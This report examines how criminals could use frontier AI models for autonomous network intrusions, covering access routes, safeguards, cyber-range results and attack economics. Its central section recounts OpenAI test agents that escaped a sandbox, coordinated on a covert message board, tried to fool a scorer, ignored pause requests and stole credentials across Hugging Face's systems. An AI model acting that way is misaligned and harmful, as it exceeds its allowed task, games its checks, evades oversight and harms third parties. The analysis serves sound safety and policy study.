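# Criminal use of frontier AI models for autonomous intrusions, and the access controls against it

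## What it means to configure a model, and who can do it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and sell access to them. The models can write software, run commands on a computer and complete long tasks with little human help, and these abilities are also useful for breaking into computer networks. In an autonomous intrusion, the model chooses and carries out most of the steps, and people set only the target or the goal.

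In July 2026, OpenAI's own models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). The incident made it a pressing question whether organised criminals could use a leading model for such an intrusion. OpenAI had arranged the test itself, with its safeguards turned down. Criminals would have to arrange something similar from outside the company, and outsiders can reach only some parts of a model's set-up.

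### Two senses of "parameters"

"Changing a model's parameters" can mean two different things. In machine learning, parameters are the numbers that a model learns from data during training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most of them are weights, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between nodes in a neural network. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately and train it further. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for releasing weights in tiers according to risk, points out that publishing them lets others modify and adapt the model as well as use it. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, or a cloud company's, and customers use it over the internet without receiving the weights.

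The other sense covers the settings that someone chooses when running a model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists several of these "inference parameters", such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and limits on how much text the model may produce. Instructions, tools, reasoning effort and budget are settings too. None of these settings changes the model's weights, so a customer who changes all of them still has the same model with the same trained behavior, including its tendency to refuse certain requests.

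### Harness and sandbox

A model cannot break into anything on its own, because it only produces output for something else to act on. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that a model can request a tool call, but other software has to execute it. That software is called the harness, or "scaffolding" in older texts and some current ones. For example, Anthropic's documentation describes the company's product Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

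*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) gives four conditions for a harness. It must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation; give the model tools to perceive and change its surroundings; manage what information the model receives at each turn; and have at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works even if the model disobeys. In practice, the harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as to open a file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the record of the task and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

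The harness does not modify the model, as Macedo notes, but it affects how much the model can achieve. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reviews evidence that the same model performs differently when the harness changes. A test score therefore measures a model and harness together, and a criminal group with clumsy software may get less out of a model than a laboratory did, while a skilled group might get more. The person who writes the harness also decides how strict its controls are.

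A sandbox is a computer environment meant to confine what an agent can reach. OpenAI runs its models' actions on cloud-hosted virtual machines that are isolated from other systems. These machines restrict which code can run and whether it can affect anything outside, and OpenAI disables internet access entirely for some tasks. Laboratories rely on sandboxes for safeguards-off tests, in which they reduce a model's refusals or switch off filters to measure the most it can do. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI states that the models under test lacked the cyber safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review systems that its products carry. Without those protections, containment depends heavily on the sandbox.

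By contrast, when a customer runs an agent on a rented computer, the agent is isolated only if the customer chooses to isolate it. The customer decides which networks the agent can reach and which passwords it holds. The provider of a hosted model sees only the instructions and tool results that the harness sends, and the model's replies. These can reveal what the agent is doing, since the model needs some account of what it is working on. But the provider cannot inspect the machine, and it may be unable to tell from text alone whether a network belongs to the customer or to a victim.

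### What safeguards can judge

Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop misuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers, account monitoring, and bans. A classifier is a separate program that reads a model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks dangerous ones. Developers combine these measures so that if one fails, the others can still stop misuse. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), safeguards were improving as of November 2025, but sophisticated attackers could still get past them about half the time in tests that gave them ten attempts.

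Security requests are hard to filter because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to search a private codebase for common weaknesses, which could come from the owner or from someone preparing a break-in. The user's stated purpose is poor evidence of which of them is asking. The researchers found that three frontier models refused one request and complied with another that asked for identical actions, purely because the introductory words differed.

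Linder and colleagues propose judging the technical content instead. They consider how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do and how much expertise the answer replaces, and weigh these against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such a request. This is a sensible way to write a refusal policy, but they concede that requests that each contribute little can add up to a serious attack, which a rule that looks at one request at a time will miss. This gap matters a great deal for autonomous intrusions, so a provider also has to watch what an account does over time.

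All of this assumes that the traffic passes through the provider. Someone who holds the weights can leave out the provider's classifiers and remove the model's trained refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) surveys research that found these refusals shallow and cheap to reverse. It also reports that researchers have weakened a hosted model's refusals through a service that let customers train it further. But removing refusals is far cheaper with public weights, and nobody can undo it.

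### Who controls which layer

Configuring a model thus means making choices at five layers, and who may make them depends on how a person got access to the model. Most software reaches a hosted model with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. Some developers also offer verified access, which gives users who pass a check a model with fewer restrictions on security work. The check is usually a form of "know your customer" (KYC), in which the company confirms a customer's identity before granting access.

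| Layer | Developer | Ordinary customer | Verified customer | User of a stolen key | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trains, stores and can alter them | No direct control | No direct control | No direct control | Full control |
| Trained refusals | Decides them in training | Cannot switch them off | May get a model with fewer, on the developer's terms | Meets the same ones as the key's owner | Can train them away |
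| Provider's classifiers | Switches them on or off | Cannot switch them off | May get looser ones, on the developer's terms | Meets the same ones as the key's owner | Can run the model without them |
| Instructions and tools | Chooses them for its own tests and products | Chooses most of them | Chooses most of them | Chooses most of them | Chooses all of them |
| Machine and network | Its own sandbox | Own or rented computer | Own or rented computer | Own or rented computer | Own or rented computer, which also runs the model |

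The bottom two rows are nearly the same in every column. Anyone who can pay for an account, or steal one, can write an agent's instructions, give it tools and connect it to the internet. A developer controls what outsiders do mainly through refusals, classifiers and the power to close accounts, and it loses all of these once someone else has the weights. Someone who steals a key gets the same restrictions as its owner, so a key taken from a verified customer could be worth more than an ordinary one.

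### Who the organised criminals are

The United Nations Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, in force since 2003, defines an "organized criminal group" but not organised crime itself. Such a group is a structured group of three or more persons that exists for a period of time and acts in concert to commit at least one serious crime for financial or other material benefit. Three people who meet on a forum and extort one company could qualify. *Definition in the Organized Crime Convention* (2018), a teaching text from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, explains that a structured group needs no formal hierarchy or fixed membership, that it need not last long, and that a crime counts as serious if the maximum penalty is at least four years in prison.

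That looseness suits cybercrime, since much of it works as a market. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the annual cybercrime assessment from the European Union's police agency, describes the trades involved. Initial access brokers sell ways into company networks. Ransomware platforms supply the software that locks a victim's files, along with sites for leaking stolen data and help with negotiating and laundering the ransom. Affiliates sign up to a platform, carry out the attacks and share the proceeds with it. Qilin, a dominant ransomware family in 2025, leaves its affiliates 80 to 85 per cent of each payment, one of the highest shares on the market. Extortion has also become a speciality. Another group, DragonForce, will analyse stolen files and draft call scripts and letters to pressure the victim, for a fee that can exceed 20 per cent of the ransom.

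Europol contrasts the open platforms with closed groups, whose members have probably worked together for years, write their own malware, host much of their own infrastructure and carry out their own attacks. An AI agent could take over the part of an affiliate's job that needs the most skill, and access to a model would be one more service to buy. A closed group has the staff to build a harness or run a model on its own machines. In April 2026 Europol still described AI that plans and executes operations by itself as a developing driver of crime.

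A lone offender falls outside the UN definition, however much damage they do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two campaigns from 2025. In one, a criminal working alone, with limited technical skills, used an AI coding agent running on a hosted model to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI for espionage. That group's purpose was spying, whereas the convention's definition requires an aim of material gain. In practice, states and criminals can be hard to tell apart. Europol reports that states use criminal networks as proxies, some of which do not know whom they are serving, while others work under coercion or in return for protection from prosecution.

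### Five routes and four conditions

A criminal group could get hold of a capable model in five ways:

1. It opens an account of its own, under real or false names, and works within whatever restrictions ordinary customers face.
2. It uses stolen or resold access. Running a model at someone else's expense through stolen keys or accounts goes by the name LLMjacking.
3. It gets into a restricted tier, by deceiving the identity check or by taking over the account of someone who passed it.
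4. It downloads an open-weight model. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put such models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.
5. It steals the weights of a closed model, from the developer or from a company that hosts it.

Downloading and theft both put the group in the last column of the table, where the developer has no control over the group. A downloaded model would be somewhat behind the frontier, but a stolen one could be at the frontier, or even one that the developer never meant to release. After the July incident, OpenAI listed tighter control over access to model weights among its security measures.

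The threat is real only if four conditions hold at once. The group must get access through one of the five routes and keep it for as long as the work takes. The safeguards that come with that route must fail to stop the work, either because someone has removed them or because they misclassify it. The model, in the harness the group has, must be capable enough for the group's chosen targets. The agent must also have enough time before the provider, the victim or the owner of the stolen key detects it. A control that reliably blocks any one of these conditions is enough to prevent the intrusion.

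Developers' published thresholds deal mostly with capability. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Jackson and colleagues examine, one way for a model to count as a "High" cyber risk is to automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach "Critical" is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a broad goal. The Berkeley researchers object that many such thresholds rest on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are weakly linked to evidence about real attacks. The objection is fair, because a benchmark cannot show whether a group could have kept its account open for a week. It also cannot show uplift, the difference between what the group achieved with AI and what it would have managed without it.

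The public cases from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on each of the four conditions, though a single case rarely covers them all. Laboratory tests mainly measure capability, because the tester supplies the access and reduces the safeguards. Criminal campaigns provide better evidence of how attackers gained access to a model, what the safeguards let through, and how long detection took.

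## OpenAI's test agents in Hugging Face's systems, July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of a laboratory test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. No criminal took part, and nobody at OpenAI had picked Hugging Face as a target. But published accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers allow a fairly detailed comparison between OpenAI's set-up and what a criminal group could arrange.

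The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks are probably impossible because the flaw gives an attacker no way in. OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. The company uses results from such tests to decide which safeguards a release needs.

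### Warning signs in May and June

The behavior began in training runs. On 12 May, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note on a shared internal service, asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. On 26 May, agents also used the service to reach the internet without permission. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the unauthorised access.

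A month later, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June and OpenAI's responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings the company missed or failed to act on. The agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The rebuild happened to erase the message board; the leaders handling the incident did not yet know that it existed or why it mattered.

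### The intrusion and its discovery

By 8 July agents had regained internet access by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the internal service they used to install software. That evening an agent with an impossible task started a new message board, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could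 remove non-public information from their report. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

The agents had no instruction to attack Hugging Face. Within hours of finding each other, they worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. But they assumed that ExploitGym's scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag, and they then spent nearly all their effort trying to fool that check. OpenAI (2026) at first described the break-in as an attempt to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from the intrusion.

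On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal credentials, and that afternoon a different agent ran its own commands on a server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access across several of the company's clusters, which are groups of connected machines. They kept collecting credentials and private data until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

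Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model the attacker had used, or whether it was an open-weight model or a hosted one with its safeguards defeated. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's own data.

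On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems, which at first seemed unrelated to the breach. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own clean-up, and OpenAI publicly disclosed the breach on 21 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI had gone a week without knowing that its agents had breached Hugging Face.

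This delay is also relevant to criminal cases. Hugging Face could not identify the model from thousands of logged actions. The two companies made the connection by comparing records, which was possible only because OpenAI had found something on its own side. If a gang had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider would have held matching records.

### How far the agents got

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to its timeline as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents were inside the company's infrastructure for only about two and a half days. OpenAI's technical report says that they ran code on 41 production workers, the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They also gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded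 four private code repositories. They took credentials, including some for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's account, reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed or led nowhere. A high failure rate matters less when each attempt takes little effort and hundreds of other agents are trying something else. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on that account, was struck by the agents' caution. Whenever they sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, they used a mode that only simulates the result. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. A ransomware gang needs an agent that will lock or delete a victim's files, and these agents never tried to do so for real. But they did get in and gain control of more machines, which is the skilled work that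 usually comes before the damage.

### OpenAI's configuration and a criminal's

The table shows how OpenAI configured the test and how much of that configuration an outside group could reproduce. A hosted account is an ordinary paid account, and the last column applies to a group that has a capable model's weights and the hardware to run it.

| OpenAI's test | With a hosted account | With the weights |
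|---|---|---|
| Internal research model, about 95 per cent of the attack | Not available | Only by stealing this model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5 per cent of the attack | Available, with safeguards | Only by stealing this model |
| No production classifiers | Not possible | Possible |
| Reduced refusals of security work | Not possible | Possible |
| Short, generic standing instructions | Possible | Possible |
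| A demanding goal | Possible, if the request gets past the safeguards | Possible |
| Very long runs | Up to the limits of the product | As long as the hardware is available |
| Tens of thousands of agents at once | Far fewer, within the account's limits | As many as the hardware can run |
| No direct internet access | Can connect the agent from the start | Can connect the agent from the start |

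The hardest part of repeating the attack would be obtaining the research model. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to persist with long tasks and to work with other agents. Only a small number of employees used it, and OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted it, so an outside group could have obtained it only by stealing the weights. In some training runs, agents also earned rewards for answers they got by breaking into parts of their environment. This flaw in the training encouraged them to do it again and probably mattered in the attack.

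There is less evidence about what GPT-5.6 Sol, a released product, can do. One Sol agent reproduced another agent's exploit and ran code on an additional Hugging Face server, but Hugging Face's permissions blocked its attempts to gain further access. Other Sol agents copied small amounts of private data, in one case with a credential found on the message board. Sol agents account for 122 of the 1,196 records that OpenAI gave METR after a search for agents that had used the board. OpenAI has not published how many Sol agents it launched, so their small share of the attack may reflect their number as much as their ability.

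A developer can lift a hosted model's safeguards for outsiders as well as for its own staff. OpenAI's classifiers interfered with METR's investigation of the attack, so the company gave the investigators access to Sol without the cyber classifiers and, for some of the work, to a version it described as "rail-free". Although this was a close arrangement with researchers OpenAI had invited, it shows that a model without these safeguards can exist outside a sealed test environment. A criminal who took over such access would have solved two of the hardest problems in the table.

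The goal is easier for a gang to replace, because it can name a victim instead of setting an impossible puzzle. On the message board, 93 per cent of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed came from the 198 that no model had solved. The agents kept looking for ways around those tasks, which eventually led them to Hugging Face. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how hard it pushed them. According to METR, OpenAI instructed each agent to use only the specified flaw, and many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task before they joined in.

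Budget is harder to assess, because OpenAI removed some figures on scale from METR's report and neither organisation gives the cost of the attack. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning tokens than its products allow (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and agents with more tokens were more likely to end up on the message board. Some agents ran for several days. METR's own costs give a rough idea of the quantities involved. Analysing the records took about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services in six days, and OpenAI had to raise the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An unknown customer using that much would attract attention.

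A gang would not need tens of thousands of agents, since most of OpenAI's took no part in the attack and many of those that did were repeating each other's work. It is not known how few would be enough. METR believes that the agents together achieved results that even a very long-running single agent probably would not have, partly because some ruined their own chances at a task to gather information for the rest. With a hosted account, a gang could run fewer agents and deliberately give them a shared message board. OpenAI's products already include a tool that lets agents cooperate.

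### Whether the usual safeguards would have worked

OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its products would have detected the attack as unsafe, and cites three pieces of evidence. Its classifiers would have flagged high-risk answers to ExploitGym tasks. In OpenAI's measurements during ExploitGym, giving models the harness and standing instructions of Codex, its coding product, could reduce the rate at which they attacked systems outside their task to less than one per cent of its original level. "Auto-review", in which a second model examines risky commands before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI calls the results for Codex's instructions and auto-review preliminary.

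Of the three measures, only the classifiers would do much against a criminal. Codex's instructions and auto-review help when an agent strays from what its user wants, but a criminal's agent would be doing what its user wants. A customer who writes a separate harness can also leave both of them out.

Some outside evidence suggests that classifiers react to this sort of material. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, and it had to switch to an open-weight model. METR's investigators had similar trouble. They think working classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although they had agreed with OpenAI that their investigation would not assess how well safeguards worked.

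Still, the logs that Hugging Face submitted were full of undisguised attack commands, and ExploitGym's tasks openly call for a working exploit, so neither case shows how the classifiers would treat someone who presented an intrusion as routine security work. Blocking many actions also might not stop an attack, since most of the agents' actions against Hugging Face failed and they still got in. A classifier's warning is much more useful if it leads the provider to close the account.

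### A warning or an upper bound

In its technical report, OpenAI predicts that attackers will refine groups of cooperating agents and use them deliberately against organisations, in attacks more sophisticated than this one. It calls this a credible near-term threat. In its public summary, OpenAI says that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities. It bases these forecasts on the speed of AI progress and on what its own agents did, and does not identify any criminal group that has tried such an attack.

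Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, was more sceptical in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, his response to OpenAI's first statement. He called the result "kind of an upper bound/proof of concept", since the company had switched off guardrails that might have prevented it. But he also expects those guardrails to be permeable, like all others so far, and notes that attackers could strip the protections from open-weight models. He therefore disagrees with OpenAI more about how much this one test proves than about where things are heading.

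The reports published in August support him on the configuration. About 95 per cent of the attack came from a model that no customer could use. The agents ran with their classifiers off and, in some cases, with budgets that no customer could buy. A group that opened an ordinary account in July 2026 would have had far fewer capabilities and resources.

"Upper bound" is too strong, though, because the test also held the agents back. They had to escape from OpenAI's environment before they could attack anyone. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of their activity on the board was aimed at getting around a check that did not exist. They got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they tried hard to mislead the automated scorer but seldom seemed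 motivated to deceive people, which criminals need to do. A criminal group could choose a victim with weaker defences than Hugging Face's, direct all of its agents at that victim from the start, and have a person step in whenever they got stuck.

Other evidence also supports OpenAI's warning. Axios reports that in the weeks that followed, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, so its advantage probably came from how OpenAI had trained it, which other developers could learn to do. The incident is good evidence that models could break into a real company in mid-2026 without anyone directing them. It is much weaker evidence of what most criminals could have done, because they would have been running a few dozen agents on a paid account with the classifiers on.

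### What noticed the agents and what stopped them

OpenAI noticed its agents several times before it stopped them, but the observations in May and the alert in June changed nothing. The crash of 4 July, a side effect of the agents' own traffic, kept them off the internet for about three days. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped simultaneously. All eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack had stopped by early that day. METR suspects that some external process shut them down, but could not establish which.

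The alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July led OpenAI to end the test, but responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also gained full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and it calculates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The test favours the system, because OpenAI had already used this incident to improve its monitoring methods. Staff who receive a serious alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A comparable rule for customers would mean suspending accounts on suspicion, which would disrupt some legitimate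 security firms whose work looks much the same.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through a detection system that uses a language model to sort security signals. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the response that weekend was slower. It ended the attack on 13 July by revoking the credentials the agents were using. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to cut off one of its customers' sandboxes, which the agents had taken over and were working from.

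Some of Hugging Face's ordinary defences had already limited the damage. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a summary of the company's timeline, reports that a list of approved connections kept the agents out of a database and a rule on what code may run blocked a malicious script. Shutting down the vulnerable component interrupted the agents' advance. These measures would have worked equally well against a model running on a criminal's own hardware, because they didn't depend on knowing which model was attacking or on help from its developer.

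## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion was an accident that nobody can repeat under different conditions to see what mattered. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs more repeatable experiments in which models attack a simulated company network, and records how far they get. In April 2026, the best model took over a small, weakly defended network in three out of ten attempts. By December, two models had beaten a much better protected network in every run they completed.

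### What a range is and how AISI scores it

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers and services on which people or models can carry out attacks. Simpler tests check one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a single program. In a range, the model has to plan a whole operation, move from machine to machine and recover when something fails.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range named The Last Ones. It divides an attack on a corporate network into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours. The network has roughly 20 machines, and the model starts with access to it already in hand, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

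AISI usually gives a model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It reports how many attempts reached the end and how many steps the model completed on average. The average helps compare models that never finish, but it doesn't show why they stall. A model may lack the skill for the next step or be unable to carry out a long task without losing track of it.

### From three in ten to every run

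Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished it in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 could complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. But by mid-May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's ranges, finishing Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six, according to Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

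The AI Security Institute (AISI) built harder simulated networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the network differs from The Last Ones in having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Experts had also reviewed the design for security, so a model could succeed only by finding a weakness that AISI did not know about.

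Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports results on a range that AISI had spent five months building and securing and expected to stay difficult for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished (an unrelated technical fault cut a twelfth short), and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and wrote their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

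Sol did not beat Zero Energy, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Sol had also run code on a Hugging Face server in July, so a model that fails on Zero Energy can still do damage in a real network, particularly alongside other agents.

### ExploitGym

ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, measures a narrower skill than a range does. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) draws its 898 tasks from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to run code with privileges it should not have and retrieve the flag. A second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and rejects the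 attempt if the first agent used a different flaw.

In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120, and GPT-5.4 solved 54. No other model solved more than 15. Mythos Preview also captured 69 flags, and GPT-5.5 another 90, through flaws other than the specified ones. The researchers excluded these to compare models on the same flaws. A criminal could use any flaw that worked, so the totals of 226 and 210 flags are the better guide to what an attacker would gain.

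The scores overstate what the models can do against normally protected software, because the researchers had switched off standard defences, many of them decades old, such as randomising where a program sits in memory. When they reran the solved tasks with those defences on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

Scores on ExploitGym have since risen. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 42.4 per cent, equivalent to about 381 tasks, against 17.5 per cent for Mythos Preview in May. The time limits and defences may have differed, so the size of the gain is uncertain. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on the original version of a separate benchmark, ExploitBench, but the model scored 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. Some of the perfect score may have come from familiarity with older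 flaws, which is a reason for caution about high scores in general.

### From a test result to a criminal capability

Criminals can do what a model did in a test only if they have access to the model, its safeguards fail, and it has enough capability and time. The same four conditions apply to any autonomous intrusion. A result from a simulated network is evidence of capability only if the model can do the same in a victim's network, a premise labelled "transfer" in the table below. The break-in must also be profitable, meaning that it earns the group more than it would have made without the model.

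The table sets the conditions of the Zero Energy test against the first four premises.

| Condition of the test | Effect on the models' success | Premise it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| AISI had the models by arrangement with OpenAI | None | Access |
| Cyber safeguards off | Raises it | Safeguards |
| No security team watching | Raises it | Time |
| Extra starting access through a setup error | Raises it | Transfer |
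| Small network, no cloud systems or real users | Could go either way | Transfer |
| No internet access | Probably lowers it | None |
| Security-reviewed design, no planted route | Lowers it | None |

The safeguards make the largest difference to a member of the public. AISI can have a model's filters disabled because it is a trusted testing partner. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters back on, it produced no exploits, and in 88.2 per cent of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. However, the researchers used their standard instructions, which did not disguise the task.

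In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get past the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get at least one request through about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, however, and an intrusion takes more than one answer. GPT-5.5's successful ExploitGym runs took an average of 257 calls to the model, each of which gives the provider another chance to notice the work and close the account.

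The best reason not to read Zero Energy as a forecast of crime is that the range had automated security controls but nobody to investigate an alert or disconnect a machine. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, against 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but was practically no better at evading detection, scoring 52 per cent against Sol's 51. The lack of progress on evasion matters most against a company with staff on watch around the clock, whereas a small firm may, like the range, have nobody watching.

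The setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no passwords, so they effectively started as intruders who already had a foothold. AISI therefore cannot say how well the models would have broken in from outside, and it plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. Starting inside the network is still realistic for organised criminals, who can buy a foothold from the initial access brokers that Europol describes.

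The network's small size gave the models less to search but also fewer openings. For instance, it had no employees to deceive, a common way into real companies. The models were also handicapped by having no internet access, which a real attacker's agent could use to look things up and download tools. AISI had good reason to be careful with internet access, because in July an agent that had it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project during an AISI test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

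AISI and Irregular disagree to some extent about how well protected a target these models can handle. AISI considers that its result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which concerns attacks on hardened targets. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened ones. The two may mean different things by "hardened", and AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. The dispute matters a good deal for a bank or a power company, but less for ordinary extortion, where the gang can choose a weakly protected victim.

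AISI describes its result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes may be capable of more. That is fair for the models, but criminals might achieve less with them, because they would have to supply for themselves several things that AISI had by arrangement. The July intrusion makes it easier to accept that results from simulated networks carry over to real ones, since it happened in a real company's network, but it too began with reduced safeguards and a developer's own models. Access will get easier with time, as AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones.

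### What $168 buys

GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy at a median cost of $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheapest run cost about $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

A ransomware affiliate who demanded $300,000 and kept 80 per cent, the lower end of what Qilin offers, would earn $240,000 from a victim who paid in full. At $168 per run, that would cover the cost of the model even if only one run in 1,400 led to a payment. If each real attack cost a hundred times as much as the test, one payment in 14 attacks would still cover it.

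The figure includes no failed attempts, because GPT-6.2 Astra never failed in this range. Failures can greatly raise the cost per success. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5's successful attempts cost about $23 each, but the average over all 898 tasks was $34.55, or about $31,000 in total for 120 successes. With failures included, each success therefore cost roughly $259, about eleven times the $23.

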